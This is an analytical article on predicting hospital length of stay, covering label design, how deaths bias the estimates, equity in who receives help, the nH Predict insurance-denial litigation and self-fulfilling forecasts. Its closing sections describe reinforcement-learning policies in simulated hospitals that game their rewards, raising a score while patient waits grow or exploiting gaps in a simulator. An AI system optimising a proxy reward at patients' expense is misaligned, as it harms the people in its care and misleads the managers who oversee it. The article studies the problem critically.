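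Hartford's models scored between 0.76 and 0.86 for discharge within 24 or 48 hours. The Oxford models, which sorted patients into four ranges of remaining stay, scored 0.83 for planned admissions and 0.72 for emergencies. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Length of Stay for General Surgery Patients*, a review of nine studies, reports scores of 0.71 to 0.83 for the more reliable models that sort patients into categories. It rates the studies' risk of bias as generally high. It also found that a model did better when it reassessed patients daily, since it had a shorter period to predict.

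A model with an AUC of about 0.8 still makes many mistakes. *Explainable Admission-Level Predictive Modeling for Prolonged Hospital Stay in Elderly Populations* (2026) describes a model that predicts stays of more than seven days at a Colombian hospital, with an AUC of 0.82. The model missed 36% of the long stays, and a third of the patients it flagged did not stay that long.

Developers can make the software miss fewer discharges by lowering the probability at which it raises an alert, but it will then raise more wrong alerts. Suppose 100 patients at Hartford's main hospital will go home in the next 48 hours. The original setting would flag about 86 patients, 60 of whom would leave in that time. After three months, staff asked for a setting that missed fewer discharges. The new setting would flag about 120 patients and find 75 of the 100, but wrong alerts would rise from 26 to 45.

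Doctors find these predictions hard too. In Oxford, they recorded a prediction for fewer than 5% of admissions. Only 21% of their predictions for emergency patients named the right day, and 54% were too early. When Wei and colleagues compared the model with doctors on the same emergency patients, the model chose the right range 44% of the time and doctors 40%. Doctors were better at spotting patients who would leave within six days, while the model was much better at spotting those who would stay for more than two weeks.

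### What a recorded stay contains

In Oxford, the AUC for emergency patients fell from 0.80 on the day after admission to 0.65 after a week. Wei and colleagues explain that patients still in hospital by then often depend on social care, and the records contain little about whether it is available. Two patients can have the same diagnosis and blood test results, but one goes home on Friday because her daughter can look after her, while the other waits ten days for a care-home place.

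Wealth and insurance also affect length of stay. Ghosh, Geisler and Ibrahim (2021), in *Racial/ethnic and socioeconomic variations in hospital length of stay*, found that poorer American patients who went home stayed 0.16 days longer than wealthier ones. Black patients stayed longer than white patients overall, but the racial differences reversed among people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Because the differences change direction with the type of insurance, illness alone is unlikely to explain them.

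A model can predict a lot about discharges from a hospital's routine alone. In *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems*, Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) forecast how many patients would leave two hospitals in the American Midwest over the next four hours. Their inputs were the time and date, recent patient movements, how long current patients had been in bed and the number of active discharge orders. At the larger hospital, the forecast explained 89% of the variation in discharges. Totals are easier to forecast than individual discharges, partly because so many patients leave in the afternoon, but apart from the discharge orders, nothing in the data reflected how well the patients were.

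A model used to plan tomorrow's beds should learn the hospital's habits, but problems arise when someone treats its forecast as the right length of stay. If a hospital has no therapists at weekends, the model will correctly predict longer stays for patients who need therapy on a Saturday. A patient who leaves on the predicted day then appears to be on time, even though she spent two extra days waiting for therapy. The forecast can also be too short, as when hospitals send heart attack patients home early on a Friday and the model learns to expect it. Retraining the model on stays that it has already influenced can entrench either pattern.

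When the label is whether a patient actually left, a good judgement can even count as a mistake. In *Large Language Models for the Prediction of Hospital Discharge*, Bell, Guzman and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the clinical notes of 1,000 inpatients and asked which would leave that day. Reviewers then examined 24 patients whom the model had wrongly expected to leave. Some were clinically ready but preferred to stay, so the model may well have been right about their health even though it was wrong about their discharge.

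The reviewers also examined 178 patients who left although the model had predicted that they would stay. The model had often given too much weight to events early in the stay, or to how complex an operation had been. The researchers used Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. But even if a model interprets the notes better, its prediction will still not match the label whenever a patient is ready to leave but stays.

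### Deaths that look like short stays

A patient's recorded stay normally ends when she goes home or dies. If she dies on the second day, the records show a two-day stay, just as they would for someone who recovered and went home that day. These invented records show the outcomes for ten sicker patients and ten less sick ones.

| Day | Ten sicker patients | Ten less sick patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 die | |
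| 4 | 2 go home | |
| 5 | 2 die | 2 go home |
| 6 | | 2 go home |
| 7 | | 2 go home |
| 8 | 2 go home | 2 go home |
| 9 | | 2 go home |
| 12 | 2 go home | |

The average stay is 6.2 days for the sicker patients and 7.0 for the others, so a model trained on total stay would learn that sicker people leave sooner. Using "left by day 8" as the label does not help, because it counts eight patients in each group as having left, including four in the sicker group who died.

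One common shortcut is to delete the patients who died. Of the six sicker patients who remain, four went home by day 8, or 67%. But nobody knows on the day of admission which patients will survive, as Brock, Barnes and colleagues (2011) point out in *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay*.

Another shortcut is to censor deaths. Censoring is a standard method for patients whose outcome is unknown, for instance because the study ended while they were still in hospital. Using it for deaths assumes that those who died would have gone home later at the same rate as everyone else. On day 4, two of the eight sicker patients still in hospital go home, and on day 8, two of the remaining four do. The estimated chance of still being in hospital is therefore 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%, and the estimated chance of having gone home is 62.5%.

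The repair is to treat death as a competing outcome, meaning an event after which going home is impossible. For each day, the calculation multiplies the share of all patients still in hospital by the share of those who go home that day, and then adds up the results:

chance of going home by day 8 = (0.8 × 2/8) + (0.4 × 2/4) = 0.4

The same calculation for deaths also gives 40%, and the other 20% of patients are still in hospital.

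| How the model treats deaths | Sicker patients home by day 8 | Less sick patients home by day 8 |
|---|---|---|
| As discharges | 80% | 80% |
| Deletes them | 67% | 80% |
| Censors them | 62.5% | 80% |
| As a competing outcome | 40% | 80% |

All the error falls on the sicker group. *Competing Risks* (Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett, 2025) proves that, in general, the more likely a group is to have the competing event, the more censoring that event overstates the group's chance of the event the model predicts. A more powerful model won't solve the problem if it also censors deaths.

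Deleting patients who died from the data can also make a harmful change look like an improvement. Brock and colleagues simulated a treatment that raised the daily rate of discharge by 15% and the daily rate of death by 50%, with 750 patients in each group. When they deleted the patients who died, a statistical test found a difference in discharge in 95% of the simulations. When they treated death as a competing outcome, the test found a difference in only 26%. A hospital that deleted these patients would be more likely to detect a benefit from this treatment than from one that sped up discharge equally and caused no extra deaths.

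When a model predicts discharge within a fixed window, such as 48 hours, developers can simply include patients who died and record that they did not go home. Hartford does this, and treats moves to a hospice the same way. Wei and colleagues also tried a single model that predicts seven outcomes, such as dying within two days or going home in three to six. It predicted length of stay about as accurately as their separate length-of-stay model, so a hospital need not give up accuracy to distinguish deaths from discharges.

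A bed manager's forecast of tomorrow's empty beds should count deaths as well as live discharges, because both free a bed. The list of patients to help home should include only those predicted to be discharged alive.

### Comparing the labels

Once staff or software act on a prediction, the label affects what they find easiest to improve.

| Label | What it makes easy to optimise | Data it needs |
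|---|---|---|
| Total stay | Cutting any day, including days of recovery | Times of admission and departure, and whether the patient died |
| Discharge alive within 24 or 48 hours | Last steps for patients who are nearly ready | Daily records, departure time and destination |
| Medically ready to leave | Recovery, or declaring patients ready too soon | A date of readiness that doctors record promptly |
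| Destination | Early booking of care, or choosing whichever place is quickest to arrange | Reliable destination codes, with hospice separate from death |
| Reason for delay | Removing a particular cause, or blaming another department | A reason for each day of delay, in consistent categories |

Hartford's doctors suggested predicting discharge within 24 and 48 hours because they wanted to find patients who could leave soon. Two days also gives case managers, the staff who arrange care after hospital, time to prepare. But this label favours patients who are already close to leaving. Someone who has waited three weeks for a nursing home may have a low predicted probability of discharge every morning, and so never get an alert.

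A separate Hartford model partly makes up for this by predicting which of three outcomes a patient will have: home without services, home with services or another facility, and death or hospice. Case managers can start arrangements early for patients expected to need services or a facility. But the model combines hospice with death, so it can't identify which patients need a hospice place.

NHS England's *PLOS* (Predicting Length of Stay) project aims to predict whether a patient will leave within 24 hours, 48 hours, 72 hours, five days or later. The team worked with hospital staff on the form of the output, and broad ranges suit the project's main purpose of planning beds. The team was aiming for a first version around April 2026 and describes the work as still in progress.

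NHS England says the tool should only indicate when a patient "might be ready to leave hospital", and should not decide whether she leaves. But a discharge date shows only when a patient left. The woman with pneumonia was ready to leave on Friday, but the model would learn from her record that she left on Tuesday.

English hospitals could use their discharge-ready dates to train two models, one to predict the time until a patient is ready to leave and another to predict the time from then until she leaves. Recovery and waiting would then have separate labels, so shortening recovery would not improve the score of a system optimised to reduce waiting. Doctors would still have to record the dates promptly.

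*Developing a decision support tool to predict delayed discharge from hospitals* (Pahlevani, Rajabi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to predicting the delay itself. It uses data from Nova Scotia to try to identify at admission the patients who will later be well enough to leave but have nowhere suitable to go. This gives staff most of the stay to look for a place, but it doesn't make more places available.

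Labels for the reason behind a delay take the most work to collect, but Hartford started small. When its software gave a high probability of discharge for a patient who was not ready, doctors in the pilot wrote down what was delaying the discharge, and the developers used these notes to improve the model. A hospital that sorted such notes into consistent categories could eventually predict the reason for a delay as well as the discharge date.

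### Who gets the help

Analysts at the University of Chicago's hospital built a model to predict which patients were likely to leave early, so that case managers could clear any last obstacles to their discharge. Adding patients' postcodes made the model more accurate. But people from poor or mostly Black neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the extra help would have gone mainly to white, better-educated and better-off patients. The analysts noticed this and began working with the hospital's equity committee. The physician Marshall Chin describes the case in the University of Chicago's *How algorithms can create inequality in health care*. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018), which Chin co-wrote, uses it as a thought experiment.

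The model was good at predicting who would leave early, but this was the wrong thing to predict. Suppose a case manager has time to help only one of two patients. The first has an 80% chance of going home within 48 hours, and help would shorten her stay by a tenth of a day. The second has a 30% chance, because people from her area often wait for home care, and help would shorten her stay by a whole day. Ranking by the chance of discharge selects the first patient, which saves nine-tenths of a bed day less than helping the second, and a more accurate model would only make that choice more consistently.

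Deleting the postcode would not be enough, because other inputs, such as insurance, can carry some of the same information. The case manager needs to know how much her help would change each patient's stay. To estimate that, a hospital needs records of who received help and who did not, ideally from a period when it assigned some of the help at random.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known case of a badly chosen label in health care, a commercial program that American health systems used to select patients for extra help. The program predicted what patients would cost, as a proxy for how ill they were. Less money was spent on Black patients because they had less access to care, so at the same risk score they were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients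 among those receiving help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to change what the program predicted, using a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this cut the bias by 86% on one measure.

These cases date from 2018 and 2019, and researchers have since tested discharge models directly. Wei and colleagues found that accuracy varied only slightly by age and specialty, and that their length-of-stay model met their fairness standard for every subgroup they examined. But ethnicity was missing for 22.5% of admissions, which weakens any comparison between ethnic groups. In *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities*, Abakasanga, Kousovista and colleagues (2025) tried two methods of reducing bias. A threshold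 optimiser adjusts the cut-off for each group after training, while exponentiated gradient builds a fairness requirement into training.

Equal accuracy would not have prevented the Chicago problem. A model can predict equally well for rich and poor patients and still direct most of the case managers' time to the rich, because they do leave sooner. Rajkomar and colleagues therefore distinguish equal performance from equal allocation, which gives each group a proportionate share of the help, adjusted for illness if necessary. Even then, an equal share of case managers' time may not benefit each group equally.

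Hillingdon Hospitals in west London plans instead to give early support to people at risk of a long stay. Imperial College Health Partners' *Using data science and AI to better predict length of stay* describes the search for software to identify them. The hospital met four suppliers, and the partners planned to test the chosen product in 2025/26. Targeting likely long stays avoids sending help to people who would have left soon anyway. But some people stay long because they are very ill, and a case manager can do little to shorten those stays.

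Before using any of these tools, a hospital can run it on last month's patients and see whom it would have ranked highest. If few of those patients come from the neighbourhoods where people waited longest after they were ready to leave, the hospital should change the label or the ranking, even if the AUC is high.

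## Deciding what staff do with a prediction

Even a model that predicts the right thing only produces a number, and someone has to tell staff what to do with it. If a model predicts that the woman with pneumonia will leave after five days, her hospital or insurer can treat that forecast as a planning aid, a default or a quota.

Staff can use a forecast as a planning aid, to start preparing for discharge early. A case manager who sees the forecast on Monday can start arranging a carer that afternoon, but the patient goes home only when her doctors think she is well enough. Hartford's hospitals use their forecasts roughly this way.

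A default takes effect unless somebody stops it. The ward books a patient's transport for the fifth day, or her insurer plans to stop paying then, and anyone who thinks she should stay longer has to object.

Under a quota, a hospital judges staff by how closely patients' stays match the forecasts. If a patient is forecast to stay five days, every day past the fifth counts against her case manager, whatever the reason.

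| Use | Effect on professional judgement | Effect on the records |
|---|---|---|
| Planning aid | Staff decide as before, with more notice | Waiting days fall, and the other days still reflect how patients recover |
| Default | Staff must spend effort to disagree | Stays cluster on the predicted day, but objections leave a trace |
| Quota | Staff lose something by disagreeing | Stays cluster on the predicted day, and objections become rare |

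Making a prediction the default can weaken staff's judgement even when they are free to object. Suppose a case manager has 40 patients, 20 of whom need longer than predicted, and each objection takes 20 minutes. Objecting for all 20 would take nearly seven hours, so she will probably leave some predictions unchallenged. A quota also gives staff a personal reason not to object. Those who expect trouble for objecting stop doing it, and a manager who sees few objections may conclude that the forecasts are accurate.

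### How a forecast became a target

The use of software can change even when its code does not. Former staff of naviHealth, a US company that manages post-acute care for insurers, say this happened with its tool nH Predict. The tool estimates how much post-acute care (rehabilitation and nursing after a hospital stay) a patient will need. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated it for the health news site STAT in 2023, in a series collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*.

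A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis and other illnesses, then answers questions such as whether the patient can read a newspaper and how much help he needs to reach the toilet. The program compares him with similar patients in a database of six million. It estimates his hours of therapy, length of stay, discharge date and the help he will need afterwards. It predicted a stay of 17 days for a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. When STAT investigated, naviHealth had not published any study of how well the tool worked in practice.

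nH Predict addressed a real problem, because some nursing homes had for decades raised their profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and many people would rather recover at home. Several former employees told STAT that the tool helped them understand what patients would need. They objected to how managers applied it after UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. One recalled that staff had used the estimate to anticipate how long a patient would stay, but that it then became "you'd better make it happen or there's consequences".

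Internal documents support part of this account. One training document told case managers to mention the predicted date on their first visit and discuss it again a day or two before the company refused further payment. If a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, the case manager was to say that the date was based on similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. But it still made the predicted date the default, because anyone who wanted the patient to stay longer had to justify it.

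Other documents describe a quota. In 2022, case managers had to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected, and in 2023 the goal became less than 1%. The quota applied to the total days for all of a case manager's patients. If the tool projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 goal was to keep their combined stays to less than 101 days.

A goal for the combined stay of all patients is more lenient than a cap on each stay, because a short stay can offset a long one. But when a case manager has few patients, whether she meets the goal depends largely on chance. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, the mean stay is ten days, and individual stays typically differ from the forecast by six days. With ten patients, she would miss the 1% goal 48% of the time by chance alone. With 300 patients, chance alone would make her miss a 3% goal 19% of the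 time and a 1% goal 39% of the time, so tightening the goal about doubles her risk of missing it.

The 2023 goal also included "short stays", which happen when patients choose to recover at home or soon go back to hospital. If a patient with a forecast of 17 days returns to hospital after three, the 14 unused days offset longer stays by the case manager's other patients. A bad outcome would therefore help her meet the goal, just as an early death can improve a hospital's readmission rate.

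A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1% goal used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and was not applied to any individual patient's care. Former case managers remembered it differently. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said her supervisor held her personally to 3% and then to 1%. The company fired her in 2023, and she said the reasons were late paperwork and missed performance goals, including length of stay. The documents show that the goal existed and appeared in a case manager's own objectives, but the evidence of how heavily managers punished people for missing it comes from a few former employees.

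### Denials, appeals and the Senate inquiry

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides who gets care. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, quotes a statement from UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum, which calls the tool "a guide" that helps families and carers understand what a patient may need. Optum says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. UnitedHealth says medical directors, who are doctors, make every decision to refuse payment.

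Even if a doctor signs every refusal, the forecast can have great influence, because it affects when the doctor reviews the case and what the case manager recommends. In 2021, naviHealth staff in at least two states complained that reviewers were ending payment for patients the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed antibiotics through a drip. A supervisor conceded that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told STAT that the company did not know of these complaints and that it trained reviewers to read all the documents.

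Dolores Millam's case shows that a forecast can conflict with a doctor's orders. She broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a 15-day stay, and UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, stopped paying a few days after that. She stayed nearly three months, and her bill reached almost $40,000 before a judge ruled that the insurer should pay in full.

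Patients who won an appeal could not always stay for long. A former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records immediately so that the company could start another review. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 and lost a third a few days later. He arrived home with a fever, returned to hospital the next day and spent three weeks there recovering from bacterial meningitis. NaviHealth said it may refuse payment again because an obstacle to going home, such as a missing ramp, has been removed, or because it disagrees with the outside reviewer.

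Appeals against decisions to end rehabilitation more than doubled across Medicare Advantage, from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022. Enrolment in these private plans was also growing, so the tools can't account for the whole increase.

A US Senate subcommittee opened an inquiry in 2023, heard testimony from Bent's widow, and reported in October 2024. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* recounts the subcommittee's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The subcommittee put the rate at 10.9% in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022.

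The rise does not show that the tool caused the denials. The company changed its managers and rules in the same period. The rate also covers requests for approval before care begins, whereas most complaints about predicted dates are about when care ends. However, one current and one former employee told STAT that the company also used the algorithm to screen advance requests until the summer of 2023. NaviHealth said only that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions.

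### What the courts have decided

Families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege the company used nH Predict in place of doctors. Members of Humana's plans filed a similar suit in Kentucky a month later, because Humana also used naviHealth.

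In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty to deal in good faith survived. Both depend on plan documents in which UnitedHealthcare told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court therefore has to determine who made those decisions, and UnitedHealth could lose even if nH Predict is accurate.

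A Kentucky judge followed similar reasoning in August 2025. Mealey's reports in *Judge* (2025) that legal claims against Humana could proceed because they largely concern whether the contract permits the use of AI in reviewing insurance claims. The surviving legal claims include fraud and breach of contract.

*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, reports that a magistrate judge ordered the company in March 2026 to hand over internal records, including every document that analyses or discusses nH Predict and the performance and pay records of care coordinators and medical directors. She refused the plaintiffs' request for the tool's source code. The pay records are likely to reveal more than the code about whether a forecast became a quota, because the code can't show what happened to an employee who disagreed with the forecast.

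In the latest dispute, the families argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance, since the premium was supposed to buy a proper review of their claims. UnitedHealth wanted to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which stops customers from challenging in court a price that a regulator has accepted. The court allowed this on 1 September, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). Three days later the company added the defence in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), where it also denied the central allegations but admitted that Lokken's plan did not cover the services he received after the denial.

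At that point the court had not decided whether the families could sue on behalf of all affected members. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for requesting this and December 2027 as the approximate trial-ready date. In its September ruling, the court asked both sides to propose new dates, so these may slip. Neither court has ruled on whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage or whether either insurer broke its contracts.

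### Why reversals on appeal are not an error rate

The plaintiffs in Minnesota allege that UnitedHealth knew its algorithm had "a 90% error rate", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The figure is the share of appealed denials that reviewers overturned, and the plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials. At those rates, patients appeal 20 and win 18. Nobody has reviewed the other 9,980, so the 90% rate is compatible with an overall error rate anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those denials were right, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

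People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate too high an estimate for all denials. But some patients with the strongest cases may be too ill or confused to appeal, or have nobody to do it for them. The only way to tell which effect is larger is to review the denials that nobody challenged.

The 0.2% is doubtful too, because the Humana suit, Barrows and Hagood's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), takes it from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Reviewers therefore reversed about 10% of all refusals, but the share that were wrong could be anywhere from 10% to about 98%, depending on how many of the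 refusals that weren't appealed were also wrong. These figures cover every kind of treatment, so they don't measure nH Predict either.

Reviewers who hear an appeal also judge the refusal to pay, not the forecast. Even a good forecast of the average stay is too short for many patients, so reversing a refusal doesn't show that the model is inaccurate. To measure wrongful denials, independent clinicians would need to review a random sample of denials that included people who never appealed. Measuring the model's error would require comparing its forecasts with how long patients needed care, which is difficult once the forecasts affect how long they get it.

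### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

A self-fulfilling prediction is one that comes true because people act on it. If an insurer stops paying on day 17 because a model predicted a 17-day stay, and the patient can't afford to stay longer, the prediction will look correct in the records.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that acting on a model's predictions can harm patients even while the model still ranks their risk accurately. One of their examples concerns radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 40 of the first group and 70 of the second survive for six months. A model trained on these results predicts worse survival for the first group, so the hospital stops treating them, believing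 the treatment is a pointless burden. But radiotherapy had been helping them, and without it only 20 survive for six months.

With these invented numbers, the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The model had predicted worse outcomes for patients with fast-growing tumours, and more of them now die, so its ranking looks better. A hospital that checked only the AUC would conclude that the policy had worked, even though it killed 20 people.

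A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with outcomes, would show that the model predicted 40% survival but only 20% of patients survived. But a developer might conclude that the model is too optimistic and retrain it to predict 20%, which would make the case for withholding treatment look even stronger.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model stays well calibrated after people begin to act on it, acting on it has not changed the outcomes it predicts. A useful planning aid should therefore become less accurate. For example, if a ward books carers sooner because of a five-day forecast, and patients go home after four days as a result, the forecast will have been a day too long.

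Retraining can turn a single bad cut-off into a steady decline. Three invented patients need 10, 17 and 24 days of rehabilitation. The model can't tell them apart, so it predicts the mean, 17, for each. Its errors are 7, 0 and 7 days, an average of 4.7. The insurer then caps stays at 17 days. The recorded stays become 10, 17 and 17, and the average error halves to 2.3 days, although the model's predictions haven't changed and one patient has lost a week of care.

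If the developers now retrain the model on the new records, it predicts their mean, 14.7 days, and that becomes the next cap.

| Cap, in days | Recorded stays | Average measured error | Days of needed care lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 17, 24 | 4.7 | 0 |
| 17 | 10, 17, 17 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 14.7 | 10, 14.7, 14.7 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 13.1 | 10, 13.1, 13.1 | 1.0 | 14.8 |

Each new cap is (10 + 2 × old cap) / 3, so the gap between the cap and 10 days shrinks by a third with each retraining. After ten rounds, the cap is about 10.1 days. The measured error is then close to zero, but the patients who needed 17 and 24 days go home after about ten days.

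This example illustrates a mechanism and is not a finding about nH Predict. NaviHealth has not disclosed exactly where its data come from, and there is no public evidence on whether it retrains the tool on stays the tool has shortened. The example also assumes that no stay exceeds the cap and that each new model is trained only on the latest records. Successful appeals, families who pay for extra days, and older records in the training data would all slow or stop the decline.

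### Comparing the safeguards

An insurer or hospital should remove individual quotas first, because the other safeguards work only if staff can disagree with a forecast without risking their jobs. Managers can still look for unusually long stays across a region and ask what caused them. But calling a target company-wide does not help if it also appears in each employee's objectives.

Staff should also be able to override a date easily and record why. Medicare already bars insurers from ending post-acute care on a predicted length of stay alone, but a rule like this achieves little if the clinician who reassesses the patient struggles to change the default. A fairer design would continue care until a clinician confirms that the patient is ready to leave, though patients would wait extra days when a clinician was late. Some facts should cancel the date automatically, such as the order for Millam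 to keep weight off her leg, or a drip prescribed beyond the predicted discharge.

The reasons staff record for overriding forecasts show managers where the forecasts fail, and Hartford's developers used such notes to improve their model. But managers can also use these records against staff. Lynch said her supervisor told her that her patients appealed too often, and a manager could similarly criticise staff for overriding too often. If overrides almost disappear, somebody should find out whether the model has improved or staff have given up challenging it.

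Overrides protect the training data as well as the patient. Suppose that in the three-patient example, overrides get each patient half of the extra days they need beyond the cap. The cap then settles at about 15.3 days instead of falling towards 10. This is still too short for two of the three patients, so overrides alone don't solve the problem.

Predicting a range of days reduces false precision. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, had an estimated stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A forecast of 10 to 24 days would have made it harder to treat her as overdue that day. But a range is less useful to someone who has to book an ambulance, and managers can undo its benefit by using the midpoint or lower end as the discharge date.

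None of these measures fully separates the training data from the model's influence. Developers could train only on stays from before the tool arrived, but those records become outdated as treatments change. They could also hide the forecast from staff for a random share of patients. This gives clean data as long as staff don't carry over habits from treating other patients. But if the forecast helps people get home sooner, patients in that group miss that benefit.

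An easier option is to record who or what ended each stay. The developers could then censor the stays that the cap cut short, as they would for patients still in hospital when a study ends. In the three-patient example, the typical stay would remain 17 days instead of falling to 14.7. The model still could not learn that the third patient needed 24 days, because her stay ended before then.

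## Letting the system search for its own way to the target

A nurse who moves a patient into a side room just before the four-hour limit knows this only stops the clock. Software can find the same kind of shortcut without anyone intending it if it has a score to raise, actions to choose from and enough attempts. The evidence so far comes from simulations of hospitals and office work, not real wards.

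### Trial and error in a simulated hospital

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, describe its main parts. The state is the information available when the software decides, such as how many patients are waiting for each ward. The action is what the software does, such as sending a patient to a particular ward. The reward is a number that scores the result, and the policy is the rule the software learns for choosing actions. In one of their examples, a patient's proper ward is full, so the software must either send her to a less suitable one or leave her boarding in the emergency department. The designers assign a penalty to each option, and the software learns which choice leads to the lower total penalty in the long run.

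A program that learns this way makes many bad choices first, so researchers train it on a simulator that generates patients, queues and stays from past records. The policy it learns can exploit gaps in the simulator as well as in the reward. If simulated patients never fall ill after going home, even a heavy penalty for readmissions will not discourage early discharge.

*Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* (Cheng, Argon and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to request ward beds before doctors have decided whom to admit. Every hour, the policy chooses how many more beds to request, based on the patients still awaiting a decision, those already boarding, and the beds that are ready or in preparation. It is trained to minimise a penalty with three parts: a fixed amount for each boarding patient, another for each prepared bed that stands empty, and the square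 of the number of beds requested that hour. The squared term discourages sudden large requests, which can slow the wards down.

The squared term can also cause an unintended delay. Suppose four patients need beds now and each hour of boarding adds a penalty of 1, one of the settings in the study. Requesting four beds at once adds a penalty of 16. Requesting two now and one in each of the next two hours adds 6, plus 3 for the extra boarding, so the policy would make two patients wait in order to smooth its requests. If the penalty for an hour of boarding were 10, it would request all four at once. Cheng and colleagues' test simulator prevents this delay with a separate rule, which requests a bed immediately when doctors admit a patient and too few beds are on order.

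In the simulation, average boarding fell from 248 minutes to between 77 and 179, depending on the policy and the charges, while prepared beds stood empty for between 1 and 95 minutes. A rule that requests one bed per expected admission cut boarding to 96 minutes and left beds empty for 35. A formula borrowed from stock control generally balanced boarding against empty beds better than the learned policy did, though the learned policy made steadier requests. In *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025), a learned policy for a children's heart-scanning laboratory only matched a simple rule and had a higher penalty after closing time. A hospital might get most of the benefit from a rule that its managers can read and check.

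The bed-request study leaves patients already on the wards out of both its cost function and its reported results. A hospital with few empty beds may be able to free one only by discharging someone. If early requests led wards to send people home too soon, the cost function would reflect only the shorter boarding. Cheng and colleagues trained the policy in one simulator and tested it in a more detailed one, which helps to catch a policy that exploits a quirk of the first simulator, but not an omission that both share.

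### A reward that improved while delays grew

*Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization* (Zhang, Hadfi and Ito, 2026) describes a simulated hospital in which each department has its own learning program. The simulator is based on about 60,000 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital records. Each program can speed up discharges by 5%, 10% or 15%, and can admit all, some or none of the department's incoming patients.

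At each step, a department loses one point for every waiting patient. It also loses points for filling more than 85% of its beds, for the staff time that faster discharge requires, and for the risk of discharging patients too soon. It earns a bonus if its queue shrinks while it is speeding up discharges. Its reward also includes a share of neighbouring departments' scores and a penalty for any rise in delay across the hospital.

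The penalty for premature discharge depends only on the speed-up that the program selects, not on how many people come to harm. At a 15% speed-up, it is about 0.5 points, half the penalty for one waiting patient. The bonus can also reward needless speed-ups. In a department with 30 beds, the smallest speed-up loses the program about 0.46 points, but if the queue is about to shrink by two patients anyway, turning on the speed-up earns a bonus of 0.6. Zhang and colleagues do not report that their programs did this.

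Their results do include a clear case of the reward improving while patients waited longer. When programs that had learned without communicating with each other chose their actions partly at random, their reward was −0.61 and patients waited a total of 2,790 hours. When the same programs always took the action they had learned to favour, the reward improved to −0.27, but the total wait rose to about 463,000 hours, with wide variation between runs. A manager who saw only the reward would have picked the second version. Zhang and colleagues attribute the long waits to poor coordination. Programs that shared information kept the total below 4,000 hours with either way of choosing actions.

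Most of that success came from controlling admissions. The communicating programs' total delay rose from 2,835 hours to 226,231 when they could not hold patients back, but only to 3,991 when they could not speed up discharges. Before using such a policy, a hospital would need to know where the patients it held back had gone, and whether anyone was still timing their wait. The study's safety check counts premature departures from intensive care, but not deaths or returns to hospital.

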